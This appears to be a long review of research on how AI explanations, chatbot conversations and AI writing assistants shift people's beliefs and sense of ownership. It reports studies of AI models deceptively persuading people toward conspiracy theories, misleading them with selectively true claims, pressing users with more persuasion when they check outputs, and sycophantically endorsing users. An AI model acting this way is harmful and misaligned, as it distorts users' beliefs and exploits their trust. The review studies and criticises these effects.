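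Prior knowledge also makes checking easier. DHInsights, a digital-health site, describes a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which explanations did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses beyond the AI's prediction alone. But the physicians' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right, so the explanations apparently helped them recognize when to doubt a diagnosis. A patient who reads the same explanation has less medical knowledge to check it against.

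A reader can sometimes reject an argument without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose an AI says that a headline about a city banning petrol cars is true because petrol cars pollute the air. They do, but the headline could still be false, and the reader can see this from the text alone. Suppose the AI's reason is instead that the council passed the ban on Tuesday. If it did, the headline is true, but the reader has to check whether it did. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry and colleagues, 2024) calls the first kind of explanation logically invalid and the second valid.

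Their main finding is that deceptive explanations can convince people more than honest ones do and can strengthen belief in misinformation. However, people believed a false headline less when the AI defended it with a logically invalid explanation than with a valid one (regression coefficient −0.35, p = 0.02).

This is weaker evidence for critical thinking than it looks. When the AI deceptively argued that a true headline was false, people who noticed the bad logic should have believed the headline more. The estimated effect was in the opposite direction (−0.31), although this could be due to chance. A deceiver can also avoid invalid arguments. A valid explanation for a wrong verdict must contain a false claim, but readers need to know the facts to spot it.

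*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) likewise found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Of the formats tested, only the one that gave arguments both for and against the answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

All these experiments showed people an explanation, but a loan-approval experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School let participants choose whether to see one. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), a Spanish version of a *Harvard Business Review* article, reports that participants acting as loan officers often chose not to learn why an AI had rated one applicant as riskier than another. The explanation could have revealed whether race or gender affected the rating. Participants skipped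 the explanation more often when their bonuses depended on repayment. Chan suggests that people avoid information that could complicate a decision or make them morally uncomfortable. A company that offers explanations therefore cannot assume that its staff read them, even when they have money at stake.

People can also ask a chatbot to defend its answer, which takes little effort but gives them no independent evidence. Research on "persuasion bombing", which Harvard D3 mentions, found that when professionals tried to check an AI's output, it could respond with pushback and more intense persuasion.

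### Conversations for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, measured belief directly, whereas most of the experiments so far measured decisions. They asked 2,724 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75. GPT-4o then argued either for or against the theory, chosen at random, until the participant ended the conversation or had sent ten messages. Participants then rated their confidence again.

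Costello and colleagues ran three experiments. The first used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard model. In the third, they instructed the standard model to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. A separate AI system with web access scored the accuracy of the model's claims from 0 to 100.

| | Change in belief, AI argued for | Change in belief, AI argued against | Accuracy of claims, for | Accuracy of claims, against |
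|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Study 2: standard model | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Study 3: told to be truthful | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 | 91 |

In the first two studies, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them. OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference, because the standard model argued for conspiracy theories just as readily when instructed to. One Study 1 participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99, and by the end the participant was calling on people to stand up to those in power. Average changes were much smaller, but they extended to conspiracy theories the conversation had not covered.

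Jones and colleagues found an advantage for truth, but it almost vanished when people were unsure of their answers. Costello and colleagues deliberately chose people who were unsure. People who firmly reject a conspiracy theory might be much harder to persuade.

Large drops in belief were also more common than large rises, which the averages don't show. In Study 1, belief fell by at least 40 points in 16 per cent of the people who heard arguments against their theory, and rose by that much in 8 per cent of those who heard arguments for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large or lasting changes. But the scale may account for some of the difference, because the group that heard arguments against the theory started at 55 on average and so had more room to fall than to rise.

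### Misleading people with accurate claims

When the model argued for conspiracy theories, telling it to be truthful cut the average rise in belief from 11.9 to 4.8 points. Its arguments against conspiracy theories remained about as effective as before. The rise was smaller partly because the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed in about 15 per cent of conversations, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those. Often it began by defending the theory and ended up arguing against it as it presented accurate information. The model was also less persuasive when it did argue for the theory.

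Costello and colleagues describe the second effect as a 67 per cent reduction compared with the standard model, but this seems to be a mistake. If x is the average change in the 85.4 per cent of conversations where the model did as instructed, then

0.854x − 0.146 × 14.4 = 4.8

which gives x ≈ 8.1 points. That is 68 per cent of the 11.9-point rise in Study 2, so about two-thirds of the effect seems to have remained and one-third to have disappeared. It also fits another of their results, that in comparable conversations arguments for a theory moved people only about 3 points less than arguments against it.

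The correction makes the instruction look less protective. When the model kept arguing for a conspiracy theory, it could still move people by about 8 points with claims that averaged 90 out of 100 for accuracy. It could do this by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context, and arranging true statements to imply something false, which psychologists call paltering. A user who checks each claim will find most of them true and may therefore trust the conclusion more. To detect the problem, she has to notice what the model left out, which again requires knowledge of the subject.

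The experiments show what a model can do when its operator tells it to mislead people, but not how often an ordinary chatbot argues for a conspiracy theory without being told to.

### Whether the beliefs last

Costello and colleagues corrected the participants they had misled. Participants first read an on-screen message that the AI might have given false information, and had to show that they understood it. They then had a second conversation, in which the model rebutted its earlier false claims. Belief fell by 17.7 points in Study 1 and 14.6 points in Study 2, ending lower than before they were misled.

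Evidence can therefore weaken new conspiracy beliefs. But this correction was close to ideal, since it came within minutes, addressed the exact claims that had persuaded each person, and began with an admission of deception. Participants also knew by then which answer the researchers considered correct, and some may have lowered their ratings because of that. Outside an experiment, a misled person has to come across a correction by chance or have some reason to look for one.

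The best evidence that AI can change beliefs for longer comes from an earlier study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which a model argued against conspiracy theories that participants already believed. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. This shows that a short conversation can have a lasting effect, which makes it more plausible that belief offloading occurs in the strict sense, where the belief must persist.

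False beliefs may not last as long as corrected ones. Most books and news reports will support someone who has stopped believing that the moon landing was faked, but they will contradict someone who has just started believing it, unless she moves to sources that agree with her. Testing this would require leaving participants misled for weeks, which is hard to justify ethically. Researchers could use harmless false claims instead, but people may have less reason to keep thinking about those.

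Regular use of AI assistants may also make people worse at judging new claims on their own. Inc. Russia reports on a four-week MIT study in which 67 people judged whether news headlines and images were genuine, with and without a GPT-4o assistant. Using the assistant improved their accuracy by 21 per cent. By the last week, their unaided performance had fallen by 15.3 per cent, although about a quarter of them believed their skills were improving. The sample was small, and a longer study is needed to confirm the decline. If the decline is real, people could become easier to mislead later even if everything the assistant told them was right.

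### When the AI agrees with the user

In the conspiracy experiments, participants liked the model better when it argued for their theory than when it argued against it. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), found it more collaborative, and said it gave them more new information. They did not consider it more biased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but it rose more when the model had promoted the theory (by 0.51 versus 0.37 points on a seven-point scale). Costello and colleagues suggest that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the model affirmed their judgement when it argued for the theory and challenged it when it argued against it.

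Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its users. Cheng and colleagues studied its effects in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. People who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these replies as better, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again.

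A quarrel may have no agreed right answer, so becoming more convinced doesn't prove that someone is mistaken. But an AI given only one side's account has little basis for making anyone more certain. And if people prefer replies that make them more convinced, they are unlikely to look for an AI that disagrees with them.

An AI's agreement can mislead people even if the AI isn't sycophantic. Sky News Arabia's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يوافقك.. وقد يزيد ثقتك بقرار خاطئ* describes an MIT framework for how people combine their own knowledge with an AI's advice. If both rely on the same information, a person may count it twice, once from her own knowledge and once from the AI's advice. In the MIT researchers' hypothetical example, a radiologist reaches a wrong diagnosis and takes the AI's agreement as independent confirmation.

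Suppose a radiologist considers two diagnoses equally likely, then sees a feature on the scan that is three times as likely under the first. The odds are now 3 to 1, so he should be 75 per cent confident in the first diagnosis. If an AI agrees because of separate evidence of equal strength, the odds become 9 to 1 and he should be 90 per cent confident. If the AI merely noticed the same feature, he should stay at 75 per cent, and treating its agreement as separate evidence would make him 15 percentage points too confident.

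A chatbot user can easily make this mistake because she often supplies most of the information herself. If she says that her colleague has been undermining her, and the chatbot replies that the behaviour does sound undermining, it is repeating her own account. The MIT researchers found that when people ignore a large enough overlap between their own information and the AI's, the person and the AI together can do worse than either alone. However, AI help improved accuracy overall when the researchers applied the framework to people's answers to physics and mathematics questions and moral dilemmas, and they do not conclude that AI advice is generally harmful.

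### Belief in real conversations

In experiments, researchers choose the topic and often tell the model what to argue. To see how often something similar happens in ordinary use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They used an AI classifier to look for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. They call the distortion of beliefs "reality distortion", which means that the user's beliefs about the world become less accurate through the interaction. For example, a user might suspect a plot against them and Claude might confidently agree.

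About 1 in 1,300 conversations in the study showed severe potential for reality distortion. At that rate, a service that handled 10 million conversations a day would produce about 7,700 such cases daily. Users also tended to give higher ratings to conversations with disempowering potential, which fits the experiments on agreement.

The classifier rated a conversation's potential to distort someone's beliefs, and in most cases it could not establish that any distortion had occurred. The rate depends on where the classifier set the threshold between mild and severe cases and on who uses Claude, so it may not apply to other chatbots.

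A more basic limitation of conversation logs as evidence about belief is that they record what users typed, but not what they believed before or after. A user who agrees with a strange claim may already have believed it. Users may also write "you're right" and drop the idea the next morning, or close the window without replying and repeat it for years. The log of the woman who asked about magnesium would probably not show her belief, because it would end when she went to buy the tablets. To measure changes in belief, researchers would need to ask users what they believe before a conversation and again some weeks later, and compare them with similar people who had not asked the chatbot.

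## How writing with AI shifts the writer's own views

In the conspiracy experiments, people read arguments that the AI made, but people also use AI to help write their own. For example, an email program might finish a mother's sentence about exams at her child's school, and she then sends the email under her own name. Research going back to the 1950s suggests that this could change her opinion about the exams, because arguing for a position can change the arguer's own mind, an effect psychologists call self-persuasion.

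### Why arguing for a view can change one's own

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) describes two early experiments on self-persuasion, published by Janis and King in 1954 and 1956. People who had to improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with moved towards that view. They moved further than people who only heard the speech or who read out a prepared one while concentrating on their delivery. Janis and King thought the improvisers had convinced themselves by rehearsing the case and thinking up new arguments for it.

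It is therefore unclear how much writing with AI should change the writer's views. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence is rather like the person reading out a prepared speech, so the sentence should affect her less than an argument she came up with herself. But if it prompts her to add her own reasons and examples, she is more like the person who improvised.

Festinger and Carlsmith explained self-persuasion differently. On their account, a person who has said something she does not believe is under pressure to make the two fit, and she can do so by changing her belief. They called the mismatch dissonance and suggested that its size depends on

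D / (D + C)

where D is the total weight of the thoughts that clash with what she said, and C is the total weight of those that fit with it, such as a good reason for having said it. A large payment is a good reason, so it should reduce the dissonance and change her belief less.

To test this, they had students spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs. They then paid 20 of the students $1, and another 20 of them $20, to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. The students later rated how enjoyable the tasks were on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was +1.35 among those paid $1, −0.05 among those paid $20, and −0.45 among 20 students who didn't have to tell anyone anything.

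A recent replication casts doubt on this explanation. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024), people wrote essays against their own views, some with more choice than others. People who chose freely cannot blame outside pressure, so they should feel more dissonance and change their minds more. *Investigators at University of Toulouse Detail Findings in Psychological Science* (Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024) reports that choice made no significant difference, but people who wrote against their own view changed their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral essay. Writing the arguments seems to affect attitudes even if dissonance isn't the reason.

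Expecting to argue for a position may be enough to shift a person's views, even if they never write anything. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, told students that they would write in favour of either a general or a career-oriented college education, and first had them judge a list of arguments for both. Although they never wrote the essays, the two groups' opinions ended up 2.7 points apart on a 20-point scale, each closer to its assigned side. Students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the arguments that supported it, but those who expected to argue against it accepted about as many arguments on each side. Greenwald concluded that arguing for the other side may change people's views largely by getting them to judge its arguments fairly. He also acknowledged that earlier experiments had not always found that arguing for a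 position persuades people more than hearing it argued.

### The first test with an AI assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, a model now long out of date. About a second and a half after they stopped typing, the assistant suggested how to continue the text, and they could accept the suggestion word by word. In one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and in the other that it is bad.

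A separate group of 500 people judged the opinion expressed in each sentence. Participants who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the assistant's side as those who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those without an assistant.

The assistant shifted the opinions in people's posts by about 0.5 standard deviations, but the opinions they reported in the survey by only about 0.2. Some people probably accepted suggestions to save time, since the effect on posts written in less than 160 seconds was almost twice as large as on posts that took four to six minutes. Anyone who judged people's beliefs by their AI-assisted posts would therefore have overestimated how much those beliefs had changed.

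Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask people what they had thought before it, because stating an opinion beforehand might have committed people to it. The answers differed slightly, by about 0.14 standard deviations, depending on which assistant people had used. Since the assistants were randomly assigned, the groups' earlier opinions should have been about the same. Some people may have remembered their old view as closer to their new one, which would make a change of mind hard to notice.

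### Five political topics

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to the abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, both were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments for testing and then wrote without suggestions.

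People who wrote with the AI assistant ended up, on average, nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help. The people who read the list shifted less than those who used the assistant, according to Cornell University's press release, *AI assistants can sway writers' attitudes, even when they're watching for bias* (2026).

About 30 per cent of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. They chose not to accept anything, so they may have differed from the others from the start. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, those who accepted nothing probably started further from the AI's position, which would make their shift look smaller than it was.

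In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. This time the assistant used GPT-4, and each person wrote about one of four topics. The suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for felons. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

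People with the assistant again moved towards its position, and people without it did not move. The researchers had measured opinions beforehand, so they could see that individuals had changed their minds rather than infer it from a difference between groups. The assistant pushed in a liberal direction on some topics and a conservative one on others, so a general drift of opinion to the left or right cannot explain the result.

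### Why warnings failed

Few people noticed the slant in the assistant's suggestions. About three-quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. In the 2023 experiment, only 10 per cent of people who agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it.

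Telling participants that the assistant was biased did not measurably reduce the shift in their views, whether they were told before writing or immediately afterwards. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested both messages in their second experiment because telling people about the bias should help if they are misled by not noticing it. The result surprised the researchers because similar warnings have protected people against misinformation.

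A likely reason is that a writer can't tell from a general warning which suggestions to reject. Opponents of the death penalty do make the Eighth Amendment argument, so a writer who checks it for bias may find nothing wrong with it. The bias lies in what the assistant leaves out, as with the accurate but misleading arguments for conspiracy theories, and telling the writer afterwards that the assistant was biased doesn't supply the missing arguments. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments worked better, but they also rebutted the specific claims that had misled each person.

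Warnings could still be useful despite these results. The researchers divided 1,097 people among several conditions, so they could have missed a small benefit. They also tested only short messages shown before or after writing, and Williams-Ceci suggests a warning might work better alongside the biased suggestions.

### What happens while people write

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how AI suggestions affect the writing itself. They had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then played back each session and asked what the person had been thinking at each point. They also analysed records of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. They found a three-step process they call reactive writing, in which people begin from the AI's suggestions instead of their own ideas.

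First, suggestions take the writer's attention. They appear when she stops typing, often while she is working out what to say next. One participant, a trained writer, said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The session records are consistent with this. People with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner. Bhat and colleagues estimate that these participants spent at least 37 seconds of a four-minute task evaluating suggestions.

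The writer then decides whether she agrees. Suppose the woman who takes magnesium starts a post about her sleep, and the assistant suggests "I fall asleep much faster now." Without the suggestion, she would have to recall how she had slept. Now she only has to judge whether the sentence seems right, which is easier, and it can seem right even if she would have written something else. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Two others said they began accepting suggestions without reading to the end after they had read and accepted several.

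Finally, the writer makes the suggestion personal. Participants shortened sentences, replaced words with ones they used more often, and added examples from their own lives, but usually kept the AI's main idea. One accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people around the world, then felt he should explain why he had said it and wrote about his own experience. He was thinking up support for the AI's claim, much as Janis and King's speakers did for the positions they had to defend.

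Two participants who disagreed with the assistant wrote replies to its points, so even the suggestions they rejected influenced what they wrote about. Participants felt in control because they could delete or change anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant offered them.

Bhat and colleagues then sorted the suggestions and essays in the session records into 20 topics. The odds that a topic appeared in a person's essay were about four times as high if that person had seen at least one suggestion on it. Each additional suggestion on a topic was associated with 4.4 more words about it, about 2 of which people had typed themselves.

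These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because its suggestions continued whatever the person had just typed. Someone who had already begun a sentence about bullying would get suggestions about bullying. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without an assistant, and people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections. So the suggestions changed what people wrote about, but the size of the effect is less certain.

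### Which explanation fits best

Self-persuasion fits the way people elaborated on the AI's ideas. It also fits the finding that views shifted more among people who used the assistant than among those who read the list, since both groups wrote essays but only the first had an AI steering what they wrote. It explains less well why people who accepted no suggestions also shifted. They may have put the AI's points into their own words, which could still have persuaded them. But if they mostly argued against the suggestions, self-persuasion should have moved them away from the AI's position. Researchers could check which they did by having judges rate their essays.

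The dissonance version of self-persuasion is the least convincing. It requires people to have written something that clashes with their beliefs, but most of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed accepted suggestions because they broadly agreed with them. Williams-Ceci also mentions self-perception theory, which holds that people infer what they think from what they have written. This doesn't require conflict, but it applies best to people without firm opinions, and many people presumably have firm opinions on the death penalty.

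A simpler explanation is that people read one-sided arguments and found them persuasive. Reading alone can change people's views. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment with 2,004 people, participants who saw an AI summary on a mock search page moved towards its position without writing anything. Reading the suggestions also explains how people could shift without accepting any.

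Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information fully explains their result, because the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, and persuasion by argument should build gradually. This is weak evidence, since a writer who accepts the first suggestion can produce a post that leans that way from the start, whether or not her opinion has changed yet.

The list's smaller effect is better evidence that exposure alone doesn't explain the shift in views, but the comparison is imperfect. People read the list once, before writing, whereas the suggestions kept appearing and matched whatever the person was writing about. The assistant may have had a larger effect only because its arguments came more often or at better moments. To separate the effect of writing from that of reading, researchers could show people a recording of someone else's session, which would keep the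 suggestions and their timing the same. If the viewers' opinions shifted as much as the writers' did, the writing would have added nothing.

The third possibility is social influence, in which people may go along with an assistant because they see it as an expert or want to do what they think is expected of them. Most participants in the 2023 experiment considered the assistant knowledgeable, and only 15 per cent of those who disagreed with it said it lacked expertise. But participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to agree with it. The failure of warnings also counts against this explanation, because people should defer less to an adviser after learning that it is biased.

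The findings fit best with a mixture of exposure and self-persuasion. The suggestions bring one side's points to mind, and the writer gives them more weight by developing them. Greenwald's study of students may show how this begins, since a person may judge an argument more generously when she reads it as possible material for her own essay than when it comes from an opponent. Williams-Ceci cautions, however, that the experiments could not identify the mechanism.

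### Ordinary assistants and lasting opinions

The researchers deliberately made all these assistants biased. In the 2023 experiment, 86 per cent of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the side it was told to favour. An ordinary assistant is unlikely to favour one side that consistently, so its effect on any one opinion is probably smaller.

An AI writing assistant can still have a slant that nobody intended. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), a study of 118 people, suggestions made Indian participants' writing more Western in style. This was a change in writing, which the 2023 experiment shows can shift much more than belief. Naaman, who worked on all the experiments with biased assistants described here, also argues that companies or others could plausibly build in a bias on purpose. He points out in Science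 News that 20,000 voters in Pennsylvania could decide an election. But a half-point shift in a survey does not necessarily change someone's vote, especially if they have strong loyalties.

The experiments with biased assistants also measured opinions soon after people had finished writing. If the suggestions work mainly by bringing one side's points to mind, the effect could fade as people remember the other side's. Two studies from the 1960s, cited by Greenwald, give some reason to expect it to last, since they found that arguing for a position had a more lasting effect than hearing the arguments. But the people in those studies had to make the case themselves. No one has tested whether opinions formed with an AI's suggestions last for weeks, or whether a person who writes with the same assistant every day keeps moving toward the side its suggestions support.

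These experiments also don't cover people who ask a chatbot to write the whole text. They may read the AI's arguments but add few of their own, so self-persuasion should be weaker. Someone who spends an hour revising the draft might persuade herself as much as if she had written it with suggestions, but she would have little reason to change her mind if she sent it unread.

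## Whether people feel that AI-assisted conclusions are their own

Revising an AI's draft may also make a writer feel that it is hers. This feeling, called psychological ownership, could affect how firmly people hold a conclusion that an AI helped them reach. If the woman who takes magnesium sees the idea as her own discovery, she may defend it against evidence that would have made her drop a chatbot's suggestion. Otherwise, she may stop taking the tablets after a week, even if they would have helped.

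### How ownership affects belief without AI

*The SPOT Effect* (Gregg, Mahadevan and Sedikides, 2017) tested whether people believe a theory more readily just because they are told it is theirs. (SPOT stands for "spontaneous preference for their own theories".) Participants read about a theory, then rated it again as they saw each new piece of evidence. For some participants, the text repeatedly described the theory as their own, while for others it described the theory as not theirs. The assignment was arbitrary, but people rated a theory as more likely to be true when it was described as theirs.

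The effect was small, at 0.23 to 0.34 standard deviations across three experiments, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Improbable Research's *Introducing the SPOT effect* (2016). If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person with the "own" theory would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if ownership made no difference. The psychology writer Christian Jarrett called the bias modest and its practical implications probably limited.

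That seems fair for a bare label. Someone who has spent an evening questioning a chatbot has a stronger connection to the conclusion than these participants had to their theory, so the effect on her could be larger. But she also knows that an AI supplied much of the reasoning, which could make the effect smaller.

*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) cites a better-known finding, the "IKEA effect" (Norton and colleagues, 2012), in which people value a product more if they put effort into assembling it, regardless of its quality. It also cites a similar effect for products that customers design themselves. The SPOT effect is more direct evidence about belief than either of these, because a person can value a shelf she built and still see that it is crooked.

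### How AI help changes the sense of ownership

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), by Draxler and colleagues, reports two early studies of personalised texts written with an AI, one with 30 people and one with 96. Participants did not consider themselves the owners or authors of AI-generated text, but they did not publicly name the AI as its author either. They gave similar reasons for claiming text as their own whether they thought an AI or a human ghostwriter had produced it. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

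Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, measured how much less ownership people feel when an AI helps them write. They had 176 people with university degrees write three professional texts of at least 200 words each. Participants wrote an email without AI. For a project proposal, they could click a button to get a suggestion for the next sentence. For a cover letter, they could ask for similar suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a style and tone coach. After each text, they rated how much it felt like their own on a seven-point scale.

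People's sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Presenting the AI as a coach therefore did little, if anything, to protect it. The AI wrote about 30 per cent of the words in the assisted texts. These texts took less mental effort to write than the emails, by about 0.9 points on another seven-point scale, and raters judged their quality to be broadly similar.

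Because the unassisted text was always an email, some of the drop could be due to the kind of text rather than the AI. People might feel less attached to a project proposal than to an email even if they wrote both alone. This explanation is less convincing for the cover letter, which is about the writer herself.

### When AI text sounds like the user

Half of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment supplied a sample of their own writing, and the AI adapted its suggestions to their style. These participants rated their ownership of the text 0.43 points higher than the other half did, even though they took about 5 percentage points more of their text from the AI.

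An AI's suggestion can match a person's style without reflecting their thinking. If people are more confident in conclusions that feel like their own, an AI that imitates their voice could make them more confident without giving them better reasons.

Supplying a writing sample takes some effort, which might have raised people's sense of ownership even if the AI had ignored the sample. Ahmed and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with 300 people who wanted to walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens. All of them answered three questions about their interests and motives, but only some received an AI-built app that used the answers. Among people who could not revise their app, those with a personalised one felt 0.42 standard deviations more ownership.

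This comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for the number of outcomes they tested. They also found no clear gain among people who could both personalise and revise their app. Draxler and colleagues had earlier found that personalising the text did not change the ghostwriter effect. Personalisation can probably increase a sense of ownership, but researchers do not yet know when.

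### Effort, control and understanding

Another way to increase people's sense of ownership is to have them write longer prompts. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), Joshi and Vogel asked people to write short stories alone or to write prompts from which an AI produced the story. The required prompt length ranged from 3 to 150 words. People who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the stories, and their comments suggested that they had thought more about the plot.

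In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2026) made short prompts inconvenient to submit rather than setting a minimum length, because ordinary chatbots do not enforce one. To submit fewer than 150 words, participants had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The 29 participants in the first experiment wrote longer prompts with both techniques and felt more ownership of the resulting stories.

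| | Typical prompt length (median) | Ownership, 0–100 (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary button | 15 words | 28 |
| Button to hold down | 35 words | 41 |
| Slider to move | 49 words | 48 |

A second experiment, with 30 new participants, added AI-generated questions about how to expand the prompt. Typical prompts grew to about 150 words when short ones were inconvenient, but people did not feel significantly more ownership than in the first experiment. In both experiments, ownership was more closely related to how mentally demanding people found the task than to how many words they wrote. Mental effort may therefore matter more than prompt length. However, everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice could explain part of the increase.

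Effort may increase people's sense of ownership even when it doesn't improve the result. One participant said that moving the slider created "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it", although moving a slider cannot make a story better or a conclusion more likely to be true. If this participant is typical, people may feel that they have earned a conclusion because reaching it was tiresome, whether or not they examined the reasons for it.

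Ahmed and colleagues detected no benefit from letting people revise their apps, which is surprising if control creates ownership. But their system may have given people little control. Each request rebuilt the whole app from the original plan, without using the current version or any earlier requests, so a second change could undo the first. People who asked for more revisions felt less ownership, but they may have asked for more because they disliked their apps.

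Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one recent task done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. They recruited through professional networks, universities and social media, and most of the 52 complete responses came from highly educated, heavy users of AI. The survey gives some idea of why people feel ownership of one task and not another, but it cannot show how common these experiences are.

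People tended to disown work when they had only approved what the AI produced. One respondent wrote, "I reviewed, I looked, I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." They felt more ownership when they led the work, rewrote it or went through several versions. Rejecting a bad answer could also increase that feeling, because it showed them what they wanted to say instead.

Respondents could feel that a result was their own without having done all the work. For a task whose result felt like their own, only 42 per cent said they could definitely have done it without AI, compared with 63 per cent for a task whose result did not. The tasks that did not feel like their own were more often routine emails, lookups and formatting. Two respondents had long wanted to make children's books or graphic novels but could not draw. They used AI illustrations to carry out their own plans and felt that the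 results were theirs.

People may hand over a task because they never cared about it and would have felt little ownership of it anyway, so it is unclear how much of the loss of ownership the AI caused. The experiments avoid this problem by assigning participants a task.

Wei and colleagues also found that people disowned work they did not understand. One respondent could not follow much of the code an AI had written and did not feel responsible for it. This is somewhat reassuring, because a person who disowns a conclusion she cannot explain is less likely to insist that it is right. But her sense of ownership depends on whether she thinks she understands the conclusion, and a fluent explanation can mislead her into thinking she does.

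### Goals written by an AI

Chi and colleagues tested whether people who feel less ownership are also less likely to act. Early in 2026, they recruited 470 American adults who had not yet made a New Year's resolution. All participants wrote at least 100 words reflecting on the past year. One group then wrote three personal goals of 30 to 50 words each. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote three goals based on each person's reflection, and participants retyped them word for word so that both groups did some typing.

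The AI's goals better met the usual criteria of being specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. A second AI model rated them 4.69 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.70 for the goals people wrote themselves. Human raters who scored 90 of the goals found a similar gap. But the people who received the AI's goals felt much less attached to them.

| | Wrote own goals | Received AI's goals |
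|---|---|---|
| Ownership, 1–7 | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment, 1–7 | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Goal reflects what I truly want, 1–7 | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Feel capable of achieving it, 1–7 | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Acted on at least two goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The last row comes from the 332 people who answered a second survey two weeks later. People who had written their own goals also remembered them more accurately. Ownership of the AI's goals had barely changed, at 4.23, so there was no sign that people had come to see them as their own.

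People felt less capable of achieving the AI's goals, though Chi and colleagues had predicted they would feel at least as capable, reasoning that clear goals should seem more attainable. This was the closest the experiment came to measuring belief, but it measured people's belief in their own ability, not whether they thought the goals were good.

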